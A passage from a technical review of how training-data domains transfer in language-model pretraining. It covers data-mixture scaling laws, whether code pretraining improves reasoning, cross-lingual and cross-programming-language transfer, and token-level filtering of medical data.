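D_k and D_m are the numbers of tokens from the two domains. If either is zero, its logarithm is log 1 = 0 and the term vanishes. Otherwise the scarcer domain sets the size of the effect. The number σ_km is the same for every benchmark. Its largest values were +2.55 for code with science and +2.40 for code with mathematics, while its value for mathematics with books was negative.

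Hamidieh and colleagues describe the effect as bonus tokens, but the implied bonuses are too large to take literally. If γ_k + γ_m were only 0.1, a σ of 2.4 with a billion tokens from each domain would multiply the effective data by about 144. The signs and ordering of the pairs' effects are more believable than their sizes.

The pairwise terms add little to the fit. For models left out of the fit, the domain-blind law had an R² of 0.41 on HumanEval and 0.20 on MBPP, while the version with single-domain coefficients reached 0.92 and 0.88. Across all the benchmarks, adding pairwise terms to that version raised the median R² from 0.906 to 0.912 but lowered the mean from 0.906 to 0.903.

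Knowing the mixture therefore matters a great deal, at least for programming benchmarks, but this doesn't show that synergy coefficients are the best way to represent it. Hamidieh and colleagues also refitted Ye and colleagues' earlier exponential law, adding model size and token count. Its median was 0.910, about the same as that of Hamidieh and colleagues' own law. On the hardest benchmark to predict, their own law reached 0.87 and the exponential law 0.55. Shukor and colleagues' additive law had a median of 0.847.

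### Why the estimates are associations

Hamidieh and colleagues did not choose the mixtures of the 52 models, so anything that varies with the mixture can affect the coefficients. Thirteen of the models come from two families trained on the Pile, which is about 15 per cent books and 27 per cent science. The others trained mostly on web pages. If the Pile models do worse on programming for some other reason, such as an older training recipe, the difference may show up in the coefficient for books.

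The eight domains also do not vary independently across the mixtures. Two directions account for 95 per cent of the variation. One is the share of code, and the other is the shares of books, science and legal text, which rise and fall together. The data can show that models with more of those three did worse on a benchmark, but give little indication of which one was responsible. The fitting method divides the effect among the three, partly by favouring small coefficients. For this reason, Hamidieh and colleagues describe their estimates as associations.

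Thirty of the models offer better evidence, because their developers removed domains such as code or Reddit and changed nothing else in the recipe. When Hamidieh and colleagues refitted the pairwise law to these models alone, the coefficient for questions and answers with web pages was +2.52, compared with +2.39 for all 52. They also refitted the single-domain law to the 28 models with at least 1 billion parameters. The 13 largest coefficients all kept their signs, but four were no longer clearly different from zero.

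Another check measured how similar the domains' texts were. Code and mathematics scored 0.31, while web pages and books scored 0.50 and showed no synergy. General similarity therefore doesn't explain the synergies. The check cannot rule out hidden overlap, however, because a small amount of code among the mathematical documents would barely change the domain's average.

### Testing the coefficients by training models

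Hamidieh and colleagues then used the single-domain coefficients to design mixtures for training new models. For each of three benchmarks they built a predicted-best and a predicted-worst mixture, in which one domain had 50 per cent of the tokens, another had 40 per cent and the remaining five had 2 per cent each. The predicted-best mixture for HumanEval was mostly mathematics and code, and the predicted-worst was mostly books and encyclopedias. A balanced mixture gave all seven domains equal shares. They trained models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and models with 150 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. The table shows their results in bits per byte.

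| Benchmark | Parameters | Balanced | Predicted best | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.268 | 1.110 | 1.503 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.818 | 1.779 | 1.935 |
| IFEval | 30 million | 1.451 | 1.513 | 1.551 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.868 | 0.721 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.643 | 1.402 | 1.591 |
| IFEval | 150 million | 1.366 | 1.324 | 1.365 |

The predicted-best mixture beat the predicted-worst one in all six comparisons, but the balanced mixture did not always rank between them. On IFEval at 30 million parameters, the predicted-best mixture was 4.3 per cent worse than the balanced one. At 150 million parameters, the predicted-worst mixture was 3.2 per cent better than the balanced one on GSM8K and practically equal to it on IFEval. Hamidieh and colleagues do not estimate how much results vary between repeated runs, so the differences of about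 0.04 on IFEval may be noise.

The success on HumanEval is real, but it is weak evidence of transfer because the best mixture contained 40 per cent code and the worst 2 per cent. Similarly, half of the best mixture for GSM8K was mathematics. These results mainly confirm that training on the target domain helps. A test of transfer to programming would keep the share of code the same and replace books with code-free mathematics. Experiments that vary only the amount of code can test transfer from code to other abilities.

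IFEval comes closest to testing transfer here, because none of the seven training domains consists of instructions and responses. The coefficients favoured a mixture with 50 per cent code and 40 per cent mathematics. That mixture did worse than the balanced one at the smaller size but 3 per cent better at the larger size.

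## Does training on code improve reasoning outside code?

Developers commonly include code in the pretraining data of general-purpose models. Code made up 17 per cent of the data for Meta's Llama 3, up from 4.5 per cent for Llama 2 (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025, *To Code, or Not to Code?*). Many developers believe that code improves reasoning in general, including on legal or logical questions that involve no programming. The fitted synergy coefficients are only associations, so a proper test of this belief needs models that differ only in the amount of code in their training data.

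Researchers can add code to a fixed amount of text, which increases the total number of training tokens, or they can replace some of the text with code and keep the total fixed. The first method tests whether code helps at all, while the second tests whether it helps more than the same amount of text. Code could improve a model when added, yet help no more than extra text would.

### The first experiments

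Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python, and compared it with two existing models trained only on text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on their four tests that did not involve programming.

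| Test | Text only, 2.6 billion | Text only, 13 billion | Text and code, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Chinese judicial examination | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |

The small model with code beat a text-only model five times its size on three of the four tests, but by less than 2 points each time. The larger model won on logic, where its score corresponds to 10 correct answers out of 22, against 9 for the model with code.

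The comparison also favoured the model with code. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, calculated that it trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion. The optimizer settings and the number of attention heads differed too. If the 13-billion-parameter model trained on only 26.5 billion tokens, it had about two per parameter, a tenth of what Hoffmann and colleagues found efficient, so it was a weak baseline for its size. The advantage also disappeared on at least one test after instruction tuning. The model with code in both pretraining and tuning scored 41.9 per cent on science, while the 2.6-billion-parameter model that had seen only text scored 44.5 per cent.

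In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each, replacing some of the text with Python in ten different proportions. The average score on 19 language tasks did not fall until Python exceeded half of the tokens, and then it fell quickly. Two tasks improved as soon as any code was included. These were bAbI, which asks questions about short stories, such as where a person or an object ended up, and WebNLG, which asks a model to turn structured facts into sentences.

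Python did no harm on most of the tasks, which is weaker evidence than an improvement in reasoning would be. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that code can double the supply of useful tokens, because a mix of 42 billion text tokens and 42 billion Python tokens did as well as 84 billion text tokens. But the tests may have been too coarse to detect the effect of having less text. Comparing the mix with a model trained on only the 42 billion text tokens would show how much the Python contributed.

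### Adding code compared with replacing text

Petty and colleagues tested both replacing text with code and adding code to a fixed amount of text, using models with 374 million parameters and five training runs for each mixture. When they replaced text with code, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which 0 to 90 per cent were code. When they added code, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of English plus up to the same amount of code. They also trained text-only models on the larger totals. Comparing a model with added code to a text-only model trained on the same total again tests replacement, but with more training tokens.

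Code helped most when the output had a formal structure. Researchers fine-tuned the models to translate English sentences into logical formulas, then tested them on sentences with familiar grammar in new positions. On the harder cases in a simplified version of this test, the fitted line rose by 14.7 points from no code to all code when code replaced text, and by 16.5 points when code was added to the text. On this task, adding code also helped more than adding the same number of tokens of English.

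The effect of code on arithmetic can depend on whether the code is added to the text or replaces some of it. Adding code raised accuracy modestly throughout. When code replaced text, accuracy rose until code made up 40 to 50 per cent of the tokens and then tended to fall. Both patterns were stronger for longer numbers.

Code also made the models worse at some tasks. When Petty and colleagues fine-tuned them to turn active sentences into passive ones, accuracy fell as the code share rose, whether code replaced text or was added to it. Models with added code had trained on as much English as the model without code, so a shortage of English can't explain their lower scores. The researchers suggest that a smaller proportion of English makes a model less sensitive to linguistic structure. Limited capacity, as in Dai and Zheng's theory of data mixing, could have the same effect in a model this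 small. Scores also fell on questions about implied meaning, shared word roots and general knowledge.

Petty and colleagues then fitted a line to the results on each non-programming task in BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tests, and compared the slopes with those from randomly shuffled data. On the multiple-choice tasks, with the total number of tokens fixed, the slopes varied more than chance would produce, and the best quarter were higher than in the shuffled data, but the average slope was not significantly different. Petty and colleagues conclude that code tends to help overall, but these statistics support a narrower claim, that code makes a model better at some tasks and worse at others.

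### Two model sizes

Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. The baseline was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another model was trained first on 200 billion tokens of code, a fifth of which was markup such as Markdown and HTML, and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90 per cent text and 10 per cent code. At 470 million parameters, this model scored 8.8 per cent higher than the baseline, in relative terms, on 11 language-reasoning tests. A model trained on equal amounts of code and text throughout gained only 3.2 per cent. Its overall share of code was similar, at 50 per cent against 55, so the order of training mattered as well as the amount of code.

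The published comparisons imply that the model trained on equal shares of code and text scored about 15 per cent below the text-only model on trivia questions, which test factual knowledge. In a separate series of 470-million-parameter models, with code shares from 0 to 100 per cent, about 25 per cent code gave the best overall results, though programming scores rose steadily with the share of code.

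The models trained with code ranked in the same order at 2.8 billion parameters, but finishing training on text hurt programming more. At the smaller size, the models that finished on text were about a third worse at programming than the model trained on equal shares of code and text, and at the larger size they were 43 to 46 per cent worse. All of these models had read code, so the percentages don't show whether the advantage over a text-only model grew. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, Aryabumi and colleagues expected their findings to hold for even larger models.

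In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures containing 25, 35 or 45 per cent code. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation between code share and accuracy was 0.12 for the smaller model and -0.68 for the larger one. Because of such reversals, they warn against using small models to choose training data.

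The reversal is weak evidence. With nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in either direction to differ reliably from zero, so the first value is compatible with no effect and the second only just passes. Across 20 benchmarks, we would expect about one such result by chance. The rest of the mixture also changed: as code rose from 25 to 45 per cent, web pages fell from 65 to 25 per cent and curated sources such as Wikipedia rose from 10 to 30 per cent. The models with more code did worse on everyday physical reasoning, but this could be because they were trained on far fewer web pages.

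### Removing only standalone code

The largest ablation, in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), points in the opposite direction from Aryabumi and colleagues' results. Zhao and colleagues built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. They put standalone programs, with comments and explanations stripped out, in a "code" domain, and web pages and notebooks that mix code with prose in a separate one. Earlier studies had often combined the two. They then removed the standalone code, kept the mixed material, and enlarged all the other domains in proportion so that the total token count stayed the same.

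The training runs were smaller than the corpus. The published recipe has 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences, which would cover 10 trillion tokens only if each sequence were about 200,000 tokens long.

Zhao and colleagues' main model was a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. The version trained with code scored 14.4 per cent lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the version trained without code. The two versions scored almost the same on GSM8K, the school word problems, but the version trained with code scored 22.6 per cent lower on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They repeated the experiment with ordinary models of 1 billion and 5 billion parameters. The table shows scores in per cent. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and ARC-Easy consists of grade-school science questions.

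| Test | 1 billion, with code | 1 billion, without | 5 billion, with code | 5 billion, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.9 | 39.5 | 52.0 | 53.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 34.0 | 47.4 | 75.0 | 78.8 |
| GSM8K | 27.0 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 63.1 |
| MATH500 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 38.0 | 45.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 4.2 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| HumanEval | 24.4 | 2.4 | 48.8 | 25.0 |

Training on code hurt general knowledge less as the models grew. The gap fell from 5.7 points to 1.8 on MMLU and from 13.4 to 3.9 on ARC-Easy, perhaps because a larger model has the capacity to learn both code and facts. On MATH500, however, the gap grew from 2.8 points to 7.4.

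The result for the hardest mathematics is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues report that code lowered the main model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, by 47 per cent. Yet both models in the table scored higher on it with code, as did two smaller mixture-of-experts models. MATH500 was the only benchmark on which the model without code scored higher at all four of these sizes. The scores have no error bars, and several summary columns for the two smaller mixture-of-experts models are identical, probably because of a copying error.

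Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies saw gains because their "code" included text that explains and applies code. Aryabumi and colleagues' code data included markup, which fits this explanation. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) removed one dataset at a time from the pretraining of models with under a billion parameters, and found that the code dataset StarCoder helped mathematics more than a dataset of mathematical web pages helped code. This also fits, because Fan and colleagues describe StarCoder as including software documentation, so the gain in mathematics need not come from programs alone. But Zhao and colleagues never removed the mixed material to test its effect, so its contribution remains an inference.

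### Why code might help

Researchers have proposed several features of code that could teach a model to reason:

- **Explicit state.** A program gives a variable a value and then changes it, so predicting later lines requires keeping track of the current value.
- **Long dependencies.** A function may be used hundreds of lines after its definition.
- **Regular structure.** Indentation, brackets and keywords show how the parts of a procedure fit together.

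The evidence that explicit state in code helps reasoning is the jump in bAbI scores, since bAbI stories require a reader to track people and objects. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested this as a possible explanation but did not test it. WebNLG scores also improved, although turning a list of facts into a sentence requires much less tracking. The evidence that long dependencies in code help is even weaker, because none of these experiments varied the distance between a definition and its use. Pretraining on the same programs cut into short pieces could test this.

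A model trained on code might write better logical formulas simply because it is better at closing brackets. Petty and colleagues tested this by counting outputs with balanced parentheses, and training on code barely changed the number. The models trained on code were better at putting the right word in the right role, which is closer to reasoning than to formatting.

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters on 120,000 programming instructions with answers in ten languages, and compared this with fine-tuning on versions of the same data with one feature of the code changed. Some changes disrupted the code's structure, for example by removing all whitespace. Others kept the layout but disrupted the meaning, for example by renaming variables or replacing keywords with nonsense. Structural changes hurt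 performance more, especially on mathematics and programming tests, and the difference was clearer in larger models.

Exact syntax mattered less. On tasks other than code generation, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code, while the same procedures written as numbered steps in English generally did worst. This suggests that the useful part of code is its visible layout of loops and branches. Programming language made little difference overall, although Java and Rust often ranked near the top on mathematics, and Python often did on language tasks.

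Waheed and colleagues also replaced each comment with a random one from elsewhere in the data, so the comments no longer described the code. Changes of this kind did relatively little harm. However, every program still followed an English instruction that described it, so the data still paired English with code.

These experiments show more about fine-tuning than about pretraining, because the models had already been pretrained and many had probably seen a lot of code. Even the basic benefit of code was modest outside mathematics and programming. Waheed and colleagues compared no fine-tuning with fine-tuning on English only, code only, and an equal mixture of the two. One of the two conditions with code was best on 64 per cent of the language tasks, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The English and code sets also contained different instructions, so the comparison does not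 isolate the effect of the answers' form.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of code-like structure using mathematical texts instead of code. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary prose and used it to pick out mathematical texts that looked like code. When these texts replaced part of the mathematics in the corpus, with the total share of mathematics unchanged, average mathematics scores rose by 17.6 per cent, though scores on GSM8K fell by 6.3 per cent. The selected texts had more steps than a standard set of competition problems and were about five times as long, so detailed worked solutions may be as good an explanation for the gain as code-like layout.

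### What is settled and what is not

Replacing some training text with code does little harm on most language tasks until code makes up somewhere between a quarter and a half of the data, and it improves performance on a few tasks with formal or step-by-step content. Larger shares of code reduce factual knowledge. The evidence for a broad gain in reasoning is much weaker, because the gains are small, depend on the test, and shrink or reverse when explanations are removed from the code.

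It is still unclear how standalone code affects difficult mathematics, because the largest experiment gave conflicting results on the hardest problems. It is also unclear how the effect changes with model size. The controlled pretraining experiments that compared sizes used ordinary models of at most 5 billion parameters, and they found performance losses that shrank with size on some tests and grew on others. A study that removed standalone code and mixed material separately, at several sizes and with repeated runs, could show which of them helps and whether the benefit grows with size.

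## Does training in one language help in another, and does model size matter?

In 2021 Christina Kim applied the effective-data method of Hernandez and colleagues to human languages. She pretrained six models of 3.3 million to 124 million parameters on English web pages, then fine-tuned them on German, Spanish or Chinese. English pretraining helped most with German, less with Spanish and least with Chinese, and it helped larger models more. Kim used a vocabulary designed for English, which splits Chinese into many more tokens, and this may partly explain the ranking.

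Researchers have since measured transfer for many more language pairs and model sizes. The largest study is ATLAS, from October 2025. Longpre and colleagues carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in more than 400 languages, and measured the loss in 48 of them. About 280 of the models trained on a single language, 240 on pairs and 120 on larger mixtures. The rest started from a multilingual model and continued training on one language.

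### The ATLAS law

The law keeps the usual form but replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number:

L = L_inf + A·N^(-a) + B·D_eff^(-b)

D_eff = S(D_t) + τ_1·S(D_1) + τ_2·S(D_2) + τ_3·S(D_3) + τ_other·S(D_other)

D_t is the number of tokens in the target language. D_1, D_2 and D_3 are the token counts for the three languages that most often accompany the target in the training mixtures, and D_other is the count for all remaining languages. Each weight τ is the number of target-language tokens that one token of the other language is worth. Suppose a model trains on 10 billion tokens of Catalan, 50 billion of Spanish and 100 billion of other languages. If a Spanish token were worth 0.2 Catalan tokens and a token from the remaining languages 0.02, the effective data for Catalan would be 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 billion tokens.

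The function S gives repeated data less weight. Repetition is unavoidable when training on languages with little text: MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili. S follows the same curve as the repetition term in Sedova and colleagues' law for scarce data.

An earlier law, from *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues), assumes that the loss on a language family depends only on that family's share of the data. Longpre and colleagues compared several laws on runs left out of the fitting. The table gives each law's R², where a negative value means that the law predicted worse than a simple average would have.

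| Law | Random fifth of the runs | Largest models | New language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law, target-language tokens only | 0.64 | -0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | 0.67 | -0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target-language tokens only | 0.70 | -0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS with one weight for all other languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS with separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

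Giving all other languages a single weight accounts for most of the improvement, so the loss in one language depends on how much text the model reads in others. Knowing which other languages it reads matters mainly for predicting new mixtures.

The weights do not depend on model size, so under the law a Spanish token counts as the same fraction of a Catalan token for a model with 10 million parameters as for one with 8 billion. In the 2021 law for English and Python, by contrast, the effective data transferred grows with the number of parameters.

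### The transfer matrix

Each score in the matrix turns the comparison between a single-language model and an evenly mixed one into a number. If the first reaches a certain loss after d tokens and the second needs d_bi tokens to match it, the score is

(2d - d_bi)/d

Longpre and colleagues used models with 2 billion parameters and set d at 42 billion tokens. A mixed model that needs 84 billion tokens therefore scores 0, one that needs 63 billion scores +0.5, and one that needs 105 billion scores -0.5.

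The researchers directly measured only pairs from ten widely used languages, such as English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi. To estimate scores for other pairs, they continued training a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss changed in every other language. They then trained a statistical model to predict the direct scores from these changes. It reached an R² of 0.85 on pairs left out of its training, but those pairs came from the same ten languages, so this check doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for rare languages.

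The strongest pairs are between related languages. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. Arabic gains most from Hebrew. French is among the five most helpful partners for 16 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. English is in the top five for more languages than any of these. Urdu and Pashto appear to hurt every other language. All of these scores are estimates.

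Language pairs that share a script or a language family tend to score higher, and script has the larger effect. The average score was -0.23 for pairs with the same script and -0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so even pairs with a shared script interfered on average. Longpre and colleagues normalized the scores before plotting them, so these averages may not convert exactly into tokens. Taken at face value, they mean that the average mixed model needed more target-language text than a model trained on that language alone, about 12 per cent more if the scripts matched and 20 per cent more if they differed.

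The amount of data may matter too. In a later summary of the work, Longpre and colleagues suggested that English, French and Spanish help so many languages because the web has a lot of varied, good text in them. They did not test this separately, and Hebrew's high ranking suggests that quantity is not the whole explanation.

Across all pairs, there was almost no correlation (-0.11) between how much language A helps B and how much B helps A. Between Chinese and Farsi, and between Russian and Vietnamese, one language helps the other much more than the reverse.

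### The cost of adding languages

The matrix covers pairs, but many developers want one model to serve dozens of languages. Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal shares of 4 to 50 languages and fitted

L = L_inf + A·K^0.11·N^(-a) + B·K^(-0.04)·D_t^(-b)

where K is the number of languages and D_t the number of tokens in each. Doubling the number of languages raises the size penalty by about 8 per cent, because the languages compete for the same parameters. It lowers the data penalty by about 3 per cent, because each language benefits a little from the others.

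With the tokens per language held constant, the fitted exponents imply that adding languages lowers the loss when the size penalty is less than about a third of the data penalty. This helps a large model with little text in each language and hurts a small model with plenty of text. The data penalty falls by the same amount at every model size, but the size penalty rises less in larger models.

To cover twice as many languages without raising the loss in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as many tokens in total, which is 17 per cent fewer tokens per language. Covering four times as many languages takes a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens. Doubling the languages therefore multiplies the training compute by 1.96. Two separate models, each covering half the languages, would need twice the original compute, so combining them saves only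 2 per cent. The saving in text per language matters more, especially for languages with little text.

The equation does not account for repetition. The kinds of languages also change as more are added, since the four-language mixtures contain only widely used languages and the 50-language mixture includes less widely used ones such as Bambara, Ewe and Guarani. The exponents may therefore differ for a developer who adds languages in another order.

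### Fine-tuning a multilingual model or starting from scratch

Longpre and colleagues compared fine-tuning a multilingual model with training a new one from scratch as ways to build a model for one language. The multilingual models had already trained on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages. At 2 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model had the lower loss at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Fine-tuning is therefore better only for training runs shorter than this, not counting the compute used for the original multilingual training.

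Part of the fine-tuned model's head start came from earlier training on the target language rather than from transfer. English made up 5 per cent of the multilingual data and each of the other tested languages about 1.4 per cent, so the model had already trained on about 14 billion tokens of the target language, or 50 billion if the target was English.

The compute at which training from scratch overtakes fine-tuning grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.65, so the number of tokens grows as the power 0.65. With a model ten times larger, fine-tuning would stay ahead for about 4.5 times as many tokens. The paper gives two constants for this relationship. One puts the crossover at about 206 billion tokens for a 2-billion-parameter model, in line with the measurements, and the other puts it at 1.9 trillion, so the first is probably correct.

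This looks like the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in models with 1 million parameters, but here the models are 2,000 times the size. Longpre and colleagues don't explain it. All their multilingual models trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the larger ones had less pretraining per parameter. That, rather than size itself, could explain why the larger models' advantage lasted longer.

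### Whether larger models showed more transfer

Larger models showed more transfer in ATLAS, mainly because a second language hurt them less. The transfer score rose modestly with model size for pairs that help each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, and more clearly, towards zero, for pairs that interfere, such as English and Chinese. The score doesn't distinguish between learning more from the second language and having more room for both. Since a bilingual model has to learn two languages with the same number of parameters as a monolingual one, some of the improvement must come from reduced competition for parameters.

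Post-training experiments show a similar pattern. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), training on more languages generally maintained or improved accuracy at mathematics and calling software tools, except in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters).

When researchers test abilities instead of loss, the answer depends on the measure. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on questions in several languages. Larger models answer more questions correctly in every language, so higher accuracy in Bengali, for example, may only reflect a better model overall, not better transfer. To separate the two, the researchers asked each question ten times in the original language, usually English, and ten times in translation, then fitted a straight line through the success rates. The slope is the fraction of the original success rate that remains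 after translation.

By this measure, transfer grew with size in some model families but not in others. OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters answered 25.4 per cent of translated factual questions correctly and the 20-billion version 18.0 per cent, but the slope was about 0.82 for both. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, Google's Gemma 3 had a slope of 0.58 with 1 billion parameters and 0.77 with 27 billion. The gap between English and the other languages, a common measure of poor transfer, was nevertheless wider for the larger model, at 6.4 points against 2.7, because the smaller one was weak in English too. The slopes have wide margins of error, and Bajpai and colleagues warn that some models may have seen the test questions in training.

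*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports that larger models are consistently better at answering factual questions across languages, with smaller gains at each step up in size. Raw accuracy and transfer don't always rise together, so such results are hard to interpret unless they adjust for how well the model answers in the original language.

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tried to separate the reasons why some languages are harder for models than others. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems, translated them into 15 languages and generated 30,000 problems with different names and numbers. They then estimated how a model's chance of answering correctly depended on its size, the amount of web text in the language, and how far the language's grammar is from English. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one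 with 10 billion did in English.

Larger models lost less accuracy in languages with little web text, but size had no statistically significant effect on the loss in languages with distant grammar (estimated effect 0.02). Grammatical distance is hard to isolate, however, because it correlates at 0.8 with the number of tokens a model needs to write the same text.

### Programming languages

Programming languages allow a similar test with less cultural variation. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. For each pair, they trained one model on 64 billion tokens of the target language and 64 billion of another, and compared it with a model trained on the same target text twice. This is an easier test than the one in ATLAS, because training on the same text a second time helps less than training on new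 text.

Six of the seven languages gained from every partner. Java gained most, with a loss 20.6 per cent lower when its partner was C#, which has similar syntax. JavaScript and TypeScript also helped each other, by 4.7 and 3.3 per cent. The exception was Python, which gained only from Java, by 1.4 per cent, and did slightly worse with each of the other five languages, although it lowered the loss on Java by 6.0 per cent and on Go by 4.8 per cent. Each mixture had one training run, so differences of a per cent or two may be noise. The losses in the paper's table conflict with those in its text, although the percentages mostly agree.

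As with human languages, similar programming languages help each other most, and the help can be greater in one direction than the other, with Python in much the same position as English. Yang and colleagues did not break the gains down by model size, so we can't tell from their matrix whether transfer between programming languages grows with scale. Their formula for mixtures, like the ATLAS law, uses the same transfer weights at every size.

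Their translation experiment did vary model size, from 0.2 billion to 7 billion parameters. The training set contained the same programs in Python and six other languages. One group of models trained on these programs in random order, and another trained on each Python program next to its translation. Neither group trained on direct translations between two non-Python languages, such as Java and Go, but in both groups larger models were better at them. In the fitted laws, halving the size penalty took about seven times the parameters for the shuffled group and 2.4 times for the paired group. The researchers suggest that the models use Python as a bridge, but did not test this directly.

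Pairing helped some languages and hurt others. At 7 billion parameters, it barely changed the average share of programming problems solved across five languages, but it raised the share for Java from 14.6 to 32.3 per cent and lowered the share for Python from 34.2 to 26.2 per cent.

### From related languages to distant domains

Languages are a favourable case for transfer because they describe the same world. A French page and a Russian page about Napoleon contain many of the same facts, and incidental bilingual text on the web links the two languages directly. English and DNA share no such content and have no equivalent of translation to link them. The results for programming languages apply even more narrowly, since all seven languages express the same kinds of procedure.

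The distance between languages affects some abilities more than others. Bajpai and colleagues found that models kept 79 per cent of their success on factual questions when the translation used the same script and 62 per cent when it did not. On mathematics, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent. Reasoning methods may therefore transfer across surface forms better than facts do, though the mathematics test was easy enough that the newest models scored near the maximum. If the same holds for more distant domains, a specialist model's reasoning might carry over while its knowledge does not.

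The ATLAS matrix also describes a different situation from a specialist starting in a new field. Its models had 42 billion tokens of the target language, so a second language could add little. Hernandez and colleagues found their largest gains with a few hundred thousand characters of Python. Two languages can interfere when data for both is plentiful, but one could still help the other a lot when data for the target is scarce. A matrix built from models with 1 million target tokens each might look very different.

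## Does transfer between domains grow with model size?

Transfer can grow with model size in three senses, and the same models can give a different answer for each.

### Three meanings of growth

Absolute skill is how well a model performs in a domain it wasn't trained on. It grows with model size if, for example, a large model trained without medical text scores higher on a medical exam than a small model trained the same way.

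Data value is the amount of target-domain data that training in another domain replaces. Effective data transferred, the quantity used in the 2021 law, is one measure of it.

Distance is how much worse a model trained without the target domain performs than a model of the same size trained with it. This distance can grow with model size even when both models improve.

The scores in this table are invented to show how the three can diverge.

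| Training data | Small model's exam score | Large model's exam score |
|---|---|---|
| General text without medicine | 30 | 45 |
| General text with medicine | 40 | 80 |

Absolute skill rises from 30 to 45, but the distance grows from 10 points to 35. The table doesn't show how the data value changes, because that depends on how much medical text each model would need to reach its score with no other training. Suppose the small model would need 1 million tokens of medical text to score 30. If the large model would need 3 million to score 45, the data value has tripled. If the large model learns medicine efficiently enough to need only half a million, the data value has halved, even though the score went up.

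The three measures also matter to different people. A regulator worried about a specialist model's abilities outside its field needs to know its absolute skill there. Someone who plans to fine-tune the model on the missing field needs to know the data value. Distance shows a developer how much ability they give up, or deliberately keep out of the model, by leaving a domain out of its training.

### Removing medicine from the training data

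The most direct way to measure distance is to remove a domain from the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a collection of educational web pages and trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether developers could keep dangerous abilities out of a model by filtering its training data. Models this small have few dangerous abilities to measure, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve the models' ability in biology, a neighbouring field.

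Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest trained on about 1.2 billion tokens and the largest on about 36 billion. The filter's definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology, viruses and neurology. It left out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry, so the filtered models still trained on a lot of text from closely related subjects.

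Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens. For the document filter, they dropped the documents that a classifier marked as medical, about 18 per cent of the total. For the token filter, another classifier labelled every token in its context, so "virus" could count as medical in one article and as computing in another. They then tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. With masking, the model still read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. With removal, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

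One reason to filter tokens is that the stray French in GPT-2's training data suggested a model can learn from short passages inside unrelated documents. A document filter must either keep such passages or discard the whole document. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, the token filter could raise the loss on medical text as much as the document filter did, while raising the loss on biology less.

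The researchers measured loss on medical articles, biology preprints, and papers from other fields such as physics and philosophy. They also removed unrelated tokens from the test texts, which avoids the problem that English comments caused in the 2021 Python tests.

### Compute slowdown

Compute slowdown expresses distance as an amount of computation. Researchers take a model trained on filtered data and note its loss on the removed domain. They then use the results for unfiltered models to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by the unfiltered model's. A slowdown of 1 means that the filter had no effect. (The appendix of the paper prints the fraction the other way up, but its results follow this definition.)

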